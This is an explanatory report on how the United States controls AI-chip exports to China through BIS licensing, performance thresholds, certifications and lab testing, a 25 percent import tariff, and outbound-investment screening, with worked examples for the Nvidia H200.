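# US licensing, tariffs and outbound-investment screening as instruments of AI-chip export control

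## Which chips are controlled, and how a ban became a conditional sale

The United States restricts sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China mainly by requiring companies to get a government license before exporting them. From October 2022 until the end of 2025, officials generally refused licenses for the most powerful chips. Since January 2026, they have been willing to license some older models, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when those chips pass through the United States on their way to China. A separate program limits American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

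In mid-November 2026, the US government extended licensing to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In the same week, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Why AI developers need these chips, and who makes them

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training or running the model mostly means multiplying the weights by other numbers and adding up the results. A graphics processing unit (GPU), or another chip built for AI, does many thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. It also reads the weights from fast memory mounted beside it, so it spends less time waiting for data. To train a leading model, developers link thousands of these chips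 in a data center. Weaker chips can do the same work, but developers then need more chips, more electricity and more connections between the chips. Past a certain size, those connections slow the whole system down.

Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, design such chips but leave the manufacturing to others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. Much of the American lead in design comes from software. Programmers have written AI code for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, for well over a decade, and moving that code to another maker's chips takes time and reduces performance. TSMC leads in manufacturing because it is skilled at producing very small transistors with few defects and at packaging processor and memory together. Engineers lay out the circuits with American design programs, and the factories use American machines for etching, deposition and inspection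 and Dutch machines for printing the patterns.

Those American programs and machines allow US law to reach a chip that never enters the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of commercial goods with possible military uses, cover goods in the United States and American goods abroad. Through the foreign direct product rule, they also cover certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. A chip that goes straight from a TSMC plant to a buyer in Shenzhen can therefore need an American license. The government kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips when it rewrote other parts of the regulations in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

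The controls had one large gap until November 2026, because a Chinese company could lawfully rent abroad the chips it could not buy. The government has long counted shipping hardware and transferring software code as exports, but in 2009 it took the position that supplying computing power over a network fell outside the regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that history.

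### The license and its review standards

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these regulations and issues the licenses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also lets it change the rules without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. BIS has used that freedom both to tighten controls and to loosen them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it defended the speed of the October 2022 controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The January 2026 relaxation took effect on the day it was published.

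An export license is permission for a particular exporter to send particular goods to a particular recipient. Most of what changed in January 2026 concerns how BIS judges license applications, rather than which chips need a license. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. Neither policy is strictly a prohibition, but the law firm Morgan Lewis judges in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the presumption of denial barred high-performance AI chips from China in practice.

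The review standard also affects whether companies apply. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year after the January 2026 change, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. A count of refusals would understate the older policy's effect, because many of the sales it prevented never became applications.

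China falls under the strict standard because it belongs to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) counted 22 countries on the list. Macau is not on it, so the chip rules name Macau separately, while Hong Kong counts as part of China. Since November 17, 2023, controlled chips have also needed a license when delivered anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

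### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate is the basic step of AI arithmetic: multiply two numbers and add a third. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed that appears on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by length largely cancels that advantage. In BIS's own example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or with 300 trillion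 on 16-bit numbers.

If a chip's total processing performance (TPP) differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts. The calculation must use the chip's speed for "dense" arithmetic. Many data sheets lead with a figure about twice as high, which the chip reaches only by skipping zeros in suitably prepared data. Nvidia advertises the H200, the strongest chip of its Hopper generation, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second on that basis. The dense figure is 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Someone who used the advertised figure would get 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the chip is too powerful for the 2026 arrangement.

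The same calculation from Nvidia's published specifications gives these results for the H200, the weaker H20 that Nvidia designed for China, and the B200 from the newer Blackwell generation.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Treatment of exports from the US to China from January 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Within the limits for case-by-case review |
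| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Within the limits for case-by-case review |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

By this measure, an H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of an H20, and a B200 has slightly more than twice that of an H200.

Under the thresholds BIS adopted in October 2023, a data-center chip with a TPP above 4,800 needs a license whatever its other features. For chips below that line, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimeters. Without it, a designer could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed under 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. A lower category covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or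 a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia plainly designed the H20 to fall outside these limits. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its performance density is 2.9 on a die of about 814 square millimeters.

TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both affect what a developer can do. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100 but runs large models faster because its memory is larger and delivers data more quickly. The H20 has a low TPP but nearly the memory bandwidth of the H200, so it is more useful for running finished models than its TPP suggests. This is presumably why the January 2026 rule requires a chip to stay under both a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, about 20,900, and BIS names that chip alongside the H200 as an example of an eligible chip.

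### The route from denial to conditional sale

BIS released the first controls on October 7, 2022, citing the use of advanced chips in weapons design, military modernization and surveillance. At first, a chip needed a license only if it had both high processing performance and a fast link to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its existing products with slower links, and continued selling to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and set the thresholds described above, which covered both chips. It also extended the controls beyond China and Macau to the other arms-embargoed countries, and to further destinations where it would normally approve a sale. The H20 was Nvidia's next product for the Chinese market.

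In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips and controlled the weights of some closed AI models (those whose weights are not published). BIS said the rule was meant to regulate the "global diffusion" of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. As an alternative to these licenses, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a single authorization to build data centers around the world, and others could obtain one for specified locations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Neither authorization covered data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

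Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That same month the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 19, 2026. The rule had moved the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a new section, and exporters began to ask whether that requirement had lapsed with the rest. BIS said on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that it had not.

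In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales. By August officials had agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue. President Trump extended this approach to far stronger chips on December 8, 2025, when he announced that the United States would allow shipments of the H200 and similar chips to approved customers in China, with a 25 percent payment to the government. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying that the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers." These are commercial reasons, whereas the 2022 controls rested on military ones. BIS also kept a security rationale. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors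 Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem."

The rules changed five weeks after the announcement, through two legal acts that both took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS moved chips under the two ceilings from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on American supply, the buyer's security and independent testing. In a January 14 proclamation, the president imposed a 25 percent import duty on a narrow group of chips that includes the H200.

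The result is a conditional sale, which requires a license, must stay within limits and can happen only after someone has paid the tariff. License applications to sell a B200 to a buyer in Beijing still face a presumption of denial, as do applications to ship an H200 to China from a third country or to sell one to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. The change did not extend to the other arms-embargoed countries, so China, the main target of the controls since 2022, now has easier terms than Belarus.

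### Who runs the three instruments

Licensing controls goods by determining which chips may go to which buyers. BIS runs it and consults other departments on individual applications, but it does not always write the rules it issues. In the first sentence of its press release for the November 2026 rule on rented chips, BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, had directed and written the rule, an unusual admission for the agency that issued it (BIS 2026).

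The tariff affects the price of chips bound for China. The president imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which permits import duties on national-security grounds after a Commerce Department investigation, and US Customs and Border Protection collects it. An import duty can apply to these exports because the licensing rule requires the chips to be tested in the United States before they go to China. A chip made in Taiwan would presumably have to enter the country first and incur the duty there, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out. Chips imported for American data centers are exempt.

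The Treasury Department screens investment through the Outbound Investment Security Program, which bans some American investments in Chinese technology companies and requires investors to notify the department of others. Congress wrote the program into law and expanded it in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The program can cut off a Chinese chip designer's access to American venture capital even if the company neither buys nor wants American chips.

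## How an export license for a China-bound AI chip is decided

Suppose an American exporter wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company, which plans to install them in a data center near Beijing and rent some to other Chinese businesses. The exporter applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. Under the rule of January 15, 2026, BIS will review the application case by case if the chip falls below two performance ceilings, the shipment leaves from the United States, and the exporter certifies facts about American supply, the buyer and the chip. If the exporter neither provides the certification nor commits to providing it before export, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

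An exporter who meets every requirement has only earned the more favorable review standard. BIS can still refuse the license.

### The two ceilings

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total memory bandwidth is the combined rate at which the processor exchanges data with its working memory, both inside the chip package and elsewhere on the board. The table shows several chips' TPP and bandwidth as a share of these limits, calculated from their makers' published specifications.

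| Chip | TPP as share of the ceiling | Memory bandwidth as share of the ceiling | Eligible on performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 11% | 62% | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 75% | 52% | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 75% | 74% | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | just under 100% | 92% | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 171% | 123% | No |

A chip must pass both tests, so a processor no faster than the H200 would still fail if it had the B200's memory. The exporter must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips and devices, but the rule doesn't limit it.

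BIS's summary of the rule limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. That would keep a company from designing a new chip to fall just under the ceilings, as Nvidia had done with the H20 under the 2023 thresholds. The amended regulations do not state this condition explicitly, but the cap on sales to China, described below, has much the same effect because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero.

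### Supply for American buyers

The exporter must first tell BIS how many H200s have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also list the chip's specifications, including memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any changes to them since launch. A manufacturer therefore cannot improve a chip and keep exporting it under the same name without telling BIS.

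The exporter must next certify that the Chinese order will not delay orders from American customers, though BIS allows for normal lead times. The certification covers existing and new orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so a delay to a B200 order would count as well as a delay to an H200 order. The exporter also agrees not to fill the Chinese order, even after approval, if doing so would delay an American one.

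The exporter must also certify that production for China will not divert manufacturing capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. This is much harder to establish. BIS can compare order books with delivery dates, but to test the capacity claim it would have to know what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. The H200 and the Blackwell chips come from closely related TSMC processes, so when capacity is short, a new batch of H200s probably displaces other chips. An exporter selling from existing stock could certify this with more confidence.

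John Moolenaar, the chair of the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department on January 14, 2026, that a global memory shortage might also make the requirements hard to meet, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The certification on diverted capacity concerns foundries, which make processors, and most memory comes from other factories. But if a memory shortage delayed American orders, the exporter could not truthfully make the certification on delays.

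BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It estimated that the additional applications would take 28.3 hours a year in total, or 17 minutes each, which suggests that it did not expect applicants to find the certifications burdensome. The estimate almost certainly leaves out the work of assembling supply data and questioning a Chinese buyer. Pillsbury calls the requirements "onerous", and ArentFox Schiff expected licenses only for exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply".

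### The 50 percent cap

The exporter must show that China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have received for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP and counts American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so for that product the rule also limits the number of chips to half.

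Nvidia does not publish H200 sales by country, so the figure used here is hypothetical. If American customers had received 1,000,000 H200s, their combined TPP would be 1,000,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 billion. The allowance would be half of that, about 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. The 10,000 chips in the example would use up 2 percent of it. If China received the full allowance, it would have one-third of the H200s shipped to the two countries.

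The allowance is cumulative and does not renew each year. Later applications might look like this:

| Hypothetical application | H200s shipped to US customers since launch | Limit for China | Already exported to China | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Second | 1,100,000 | 550,000 | 300,000 | 250,000 |
| Third | 1,100,000 | 550,000 | 540,000 | 10,000 |

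Every two additional H200s sold in the United States raise the limit on shipments to China by one. By the third application, American buyers have switched to newer chips, so the limit has stopped growing. The exporter could still ship its 10,000 chips, but after that nobody could ship more until American H200 sales resumed.

Limiting the comparison to the same product makes a large difference. A million B200s sold in the United States add nothing to the American total under the actual rule. If BIS had counted every AI chip sold there, they would have added 36 billion and made room for about 1.1 million more H200s in China. But each eligible product has its own cap, so Chinese companies could buy MI325Xs in addition to their full allowance of H200s.

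The cap appears to cover all exports of the product, whoever ships it. A server manufacturer applying to export H200s would therefore need figures from Nvidia and perhaps from other exporters. BIS can check the China figure against export filings, but the US figure depends on company sales records and on whether customers really used the chips in the United States. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries do not count toward the cap.

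### The buyer and its remote users

In the remaining certifications, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No party to the sale may be on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations subject to special license requirements, or under certain US sanctions. The same exclusions apply to anyone who would use the chips over a network.

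The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's Know Your Customer procedures, which are its checks on who its customers are and what they intend to do, and an account of the data center's physical security. It must also list any intended remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. For a Chinese cloud provider, that could mean most of its customers. The list covers the customers intended at the time of the application, but cloud providers constantly take on new ones.

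If the buyer rents out computing power, as the company in the example does, BIS adds conditions on models trained on the chips. The exporter must verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not transfer those models' weights to any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorizes the transfer. The buyer and its customers also may not give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

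Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop them from publishing the weights of a model trained on rented H200s unless BIS agreed. The condition applies only where the buyer or end user provides computing as a service, so it would not restrict a developer that bought H200s and kept them all for its own use. A prohibited military user could download the published weights in either case.

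These certifications depend on trust more than the others do. BIS can check the names on an application against its own lists and judge whether the buyer's written procedures look adequate, but it is much less able to find out whether the buyer follows them. American officials can inspect a site in China only by arrangement with the Chinese government, and even if they found all 10,000 chips in their racks, they would learn little about who was using them remotely. The exporter also mostly has to take the buyer's word. A willfully false statement to BIS can bring up to 20 years in prison, which gives an exporter a strong reason to be careful about its own sales figures, but the penalty is a weaker safeguard against a customer's false statement that the exporter had no reason to doubt.

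### Testing by an independent laboratory

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the application. The laboratory chooses a sample of chips from the batch and checks their TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity. It certifies the results to the exporter, who sends the certificate to BIS.

BIS requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States and to do the testing there. No company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export beyond its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until the exporter names a replacement.

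This requirement is the easiest to verify because the laboratory can measure the chips directly. Testing would catch a shipment of B200s labeled as H200s if the sample included one. It provides no information about the buyer, American supply or later use. In its press release of January 13, 2026, BIS described the tests as verifying the product's "performance and security", but the rule lists only measures of performance and capacity.

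### Applications that still face a presumption of denial

BIS still applies a presumption of denial to license applications for B200s, for H200s shipped from a third country and for H200s going to Chinese-owned users abroad. Even thorough customer procedures and laboratory reports do not qualify these applications for case-by-case review.

The presumption of denial also covers transfers within China. If the internet company near Beijing wanted to resell some of its H200s to another Chinese company, it would need a new license and should expect a refusal. In principle this keeps the chips with the buyer that BIS approved, but BIS can enforce the rule only if it learns of a transfer.

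Although the policy is aimed at China, it gives a Chinese company a better chance of buying H200s for use at home than for use in a country friendly to the United States. The internet company can qualify for case-by-case review at its data center near Beijing, but a subsidiary that ordered the same chips for a data center in Malaysia would not.

A company headquartered in Beijing could seem to fall under both standards, so BIS provided that the new policy governs when an application meets the criteria of more than one policy. It also amended a separate rule on supercomputers and chip manufacturing so that an eligible H200 application would not face a stricter standard under that rule.

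### Review by BIS and other departments

The January rule says only that "BIS and reviewing agencies" will decide each application. The general procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995. BIS has nine days to refer an application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, unless they have waived review. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If a department does not respond in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

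When the departments disagree, the application goes to an interagency Operating Committee. Its chair, who comes from the Commerce Department, considers the other departments' views and makes the decision. A department that still objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The order requires each case to be resolved or referred to the president within 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant.

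This procedure also applied before 2026, but the change in review standard made a sale harder to oppose. An official who opposed an H200 sale could previously cite the written presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, that official must explain why the particular sale is dangerous, and the rule includes no method for weighing the risk of military use against the commercial benefits.

A license covers only the transaction described in the application, so approval to sell 10,000 H200s to one company would not permit a sale of 20,000 or a delivery to someone else. BIS can attach further conditions, such as limits on resale or remote access, or a requirement that the exporter report on deliveries and use. Licenses normally last four years, but BIS can change, suspend or revoke them without notice.

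In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require a certification to congressional committees 30 days before BIS approves a license to export advanced chips to China and certain other countries. The bill would also cover reexports and transfers within a country, according to Pillsbury.

### The approvals and the pressure to grant them

Federal law generally keeps license applications confidential, so the public record of approvals consists largely of press reports and company statements. Reuters has counted 10 Chinese companies with American approval to buy H200s, so case-by-case review has led to some approvals. The count does not include how many chips those companies may buy or how many applications BIS refused. It also cannot be used to infer how many chips arrived, because Beijing has restricted purchases as well.

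There is also evidence that the reviews came under political pressure. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to two of the three, he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

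The account rests on unnamed sources, and Stanciuc notes that her publication, The Next Web, had not independently verified it. Even if it is accurate, the approvals may have been proper, because the Commerce Department's chair can overrule an objection at the first stage, and the decision stands unless the objecting department appeals. The pressure for speed is perhaps more worrying, because the claims about remote users and military links take time to investigate. An official in a hurry can check the chip's specifications in minutes, but would probably have to accept much of what the buyer says about its customers.

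Many other American exporters reported long delays in getting licenses for exports to China in an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, described in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026). Of the companies with delayed products, 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council's members want to sell to China, so they have an interest in faster approvals. But if both accounts are right, BIS was hurrying licenses for some of the most sensitive products it controls while applications for more ordinary goods waited.

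### Whether the policy changed later in 2026

The January policy appears to have remained in force through early December 2026. The November 19 rule on rented chips is the most likely to have changed it, since that rule amended several of the same parts of the export regulations. However, neither the summary of changes at the start of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) nor Morrison Foerster's overview lists new ceilings, certifications or review standards for H200 exports to China. The change that BIS describes to the section containing the January policy extends the license requirement to five more countries where it sees a high risk of diversion.

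The November rule could still affect the company in the example. Its new license requirement covers data centers "wherever located" that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which on its face includes a cloud provider near Beijing. The practical difference may be small, because such a provider already needs a license for its H200s and BIS says it will review applications under the new requirement case by case as well. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could revise it afterward.

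Nvidia's decision in November to stop selling licensed Hopper chips to China did not change the law. Nvidia or another exporter could still apply to sell H200s under the January terms.

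## How the 25 percent tariff takes a share of each sale

An exporter with a license to send 10,000 H200s to China also owes the 25 percent import duty when the chips enter the United States for testing. Officials could not charge the exporter when the chips left the country, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licenses. An earlier deal for the weaker H20 faced both legal problems.

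### The 15 percent deal of August 2025

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their China revenue from two comparable chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for licenses to sell them there. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had not published any regulation requiring it. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2025).

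Nvidia reported about $60 million of H20 revenue under the August licenses, so the government's 15 percent share would have been about $9 million. Whether the government could legally take that share mattered more than the amount, because if it could, it could presumably take a share of any export it controls.

Under the Constitution's Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In 1996 it struck down a federal insurance tax as applied to exports in transit, although the tax did not single out exports. In 1998 it struck down a harbor charge on exported cargo. The government had defended the charge as a fee for using the ports, but the amount depended on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of port use. A 15 percent share of revenue has the same weakness, because BIS does not do ten times as much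 work on a license for $100 million of chips as on one for $10 million.

The Export Control Reform Act is a separate obstacle. It bars any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application.

That the companies agreed to pay is a weak argument for calling the payment a contract rather than a tax, because the government controls the only lawful way to make the sale. A defender of the deal could more easily argue that a share of later sales is not an application fee, but that reading would let any agency avoid the ban on such fees by collecting its money after approval. The companies with the best grounds to sue were also asking for licenses, so they had little reason to test either argument in court.

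### From Taiwan to China by way of a US laboratory

An import duty avoids the most obvious legal objections because the Constitution allows such duties and Section 232 lets the president impose them without a new vote in Congress. But a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would not owe a US import duty, so the charge depends on the licensing rule's requirement that chips be tested in the United States.

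When a shipment arrives, the importer declares the shipment and its value to US Customs and Border Protection under a tariff heading created for these chips. The duty applies at "entry for consumption", the ordinary procedure for bringing foreign goods into American commerce, even if the importer plans to re-export the chips within days. The chips leave for China once the laboratory has certified its results.

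Importers who only want to pass goods through the United States can usually avoid duty or recover it. One way to avoid it is to ship the goods through a foreign trade zone, a site on American soil that counts as outside the customs territory. That does not work here because the testing must be done inside the customs territory, as Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) points out.

Importers can usually claim drawback, a refund of 99 percent of the duty, when they export goods again unused. Testing does not normally count as use, so an H200 that had only been tested in a laboratory would probably have qualified. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the presidential proclamation that created the duty, rules out drawback. Without that clause, the government would have had to return nearly all the money.

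Customs law also lets importers bring in some goods temporarily without paying duty if they post a bond and export the goods within a year. One category covers goods brought in for testing. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), provisions of this kind remain available for the covered chips. But temporary entry generally excludes goods imported for sale, and Nvidia (2026) treats the duty as payable on any H200 it ships under its licenses.

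The exporter pays the tariff before knowing whether the chips will reach the customer. If the Chinese government refuses to let them in, the US government keeps the money.

### Which chips pay the duty

The proclamation of January 14, 2026, covers products in two narrow performance bands. The first band is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives two examples, the H200 in the first band and AMD's MI325X in the second. The duty also applies to boards and servers that contain a covered chip.

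These bands do not match the ceilings in the licensing rule. The table compares them, using the makers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within the license ceilings? | Within the tariff bands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
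| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No | No |

The 25 percent charge applies to only two products, not to licensed sales in general. An exporter could therefore seek a license for H100s under the favorable review standard and owe nothing under this proclamation. The gap probably costs the government little revenue, because the H100 and MI300X are older products and Chinese buyers prefer the H200.

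Most H200s that stay in the United States are exempt from the tariff. The largest exemption covers American data centers, which the proclamation defines as facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. That is enough power for roughly 60,000 to 80,000 H200s, so a smaller commercial data center would have to qualify under another exemption. Other exemptions cover research and development, repairs, government use, consumer electronics, civil industry and "startups", which can have annual revenue of up to about $1.2 billion. The commerce secretary can also exempt other uses that he thinks strengthen American supply chains.

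The tariff does not exempt chips that are imported for testing and then re-exported. So it nominally applies to imports from every country but falls mainly on chips bound for China.

### The argument that it is still an export tax

That pattern gives an opponent of the duty a reasonable argument under the Export Clause. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court described the clause as covering duties imposed on goods because of their "intended exportation", as well as duties on goods already on their way out. An importer pays nothing on an H200 bound for a large data center in Texas, but 25 percent on an identical one bound for Beijing. BIS will not let the Beijing chip go to China unless it first enters the United States, and the importer cannot get the duty back when the chip leaves. An importer could raise this argument by seeking a refund in the Court of International Trade.

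The government would reply that the duty attaches on arrival, before the export begins. It could cite *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), in which the Court held that goods made for export are still subject to ordinary taxes that apply before shipment. It could also note that some H200s for domestic use are subject to the duty, such as those for a large company's 50-megawatt data center. This reply has some force, but the tax in *Cornell* fell equally on cheese for American and foreign buyers, while the chip duty treats the two very differently. A court would have to decide how much the few taxable domestic uses matter.

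An opponent could also challenge the duty under Section 232, which concerns imports that threaten national security. The commerce secretary found that imports of AI chips are a threat when they do not contribute to the American technology supply chain. Chips that spend a few days in a laboratory contribute little to it, but they enter the country only because BIS requires them to, and taxing them does not obviously reduce American dependence on foreign factories.

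The government has the stronger position here. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under the same statute, and judges have since been reluctant to second-guess a president's national security judgments. Wilson Sonsini also noted in January that the tariff did not rely on the emergency powers then being challenged in the Supreme Court, so a ruling against tariffs imposed under those powers would leave it in place.

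On balance, the duty is much less vulnerable to legal challenge than the 15 percent deal. It has a statutory basis and a published rate, and customs officers collect it under ordinary procedures. The Export Clause argument is the more serious of the two arguments against the duty, and it depends on reading the tariff, the testing rule and the denial of refunds together.

### Why 25 percent of the value may not be 25 percent of the price

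Customs officers apply the 25 percent rate to the value of the chips at entry, which can be much lower than what the Chinese customer pays. Customs value is normally the price in the sale that brings the goods to the United States. If Nvidia sells H200 boards to a server maker that imports them, the value would be close to Nvidia's selling price. If Nvidia imports chips it bought from its manufacturers, the value could be closer to the cost of production. Importers must add the value of some design work they supply to a foreign factory, but not design work done in the United States. A large part of what buyers pay Nvidia for might then go untaxed.

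Nvidia does not publish the price or customs value of an H200 for China, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose it sells the 10,000 chips for $30,000 each, or $300 million in all, and they cost a quarter of that to produce. That share is about average for Nvidia, which reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the fiscal quarter that ended on October 25, 2026.

| Method | Amount on which the charge is calculated | Rate | Payment to the government | Share of the sale price |
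|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue, as in the 2025 deal | $300 million | 15% | $45 million | 15% |
| Duty, if customs value equals the sale price | $300 million | 25% | $75 million | 25% |
| Duty, if customs value equals the production cost | $75 million | 25% | $18.75 million | 6.25% |

The government had asked for a 15 percent share of H20 sales. The 25 percent tariff would bring in more than that per dollar of sales only if the customs value is above 60 percent of the sale price.

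### How much money the duty can raise

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne. A 25 percent duty on those sales could yield at most $600 million. The true figure is probably lower. It would be about $150 million if the customs value were close to Nvidia's average production cost, and this proclamation would have imposed no duty on any H20s among the sales.

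In the previous quarter, licensed H200 shipments brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue. The 25 percent duty on those shipments would add at most about $220 million, bringing the six-month total to at most about $820 million. Duty on AMD's sales would be additional. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and left them out of its forecast, so the duty will presumably raise very little from the company in the current quarter.

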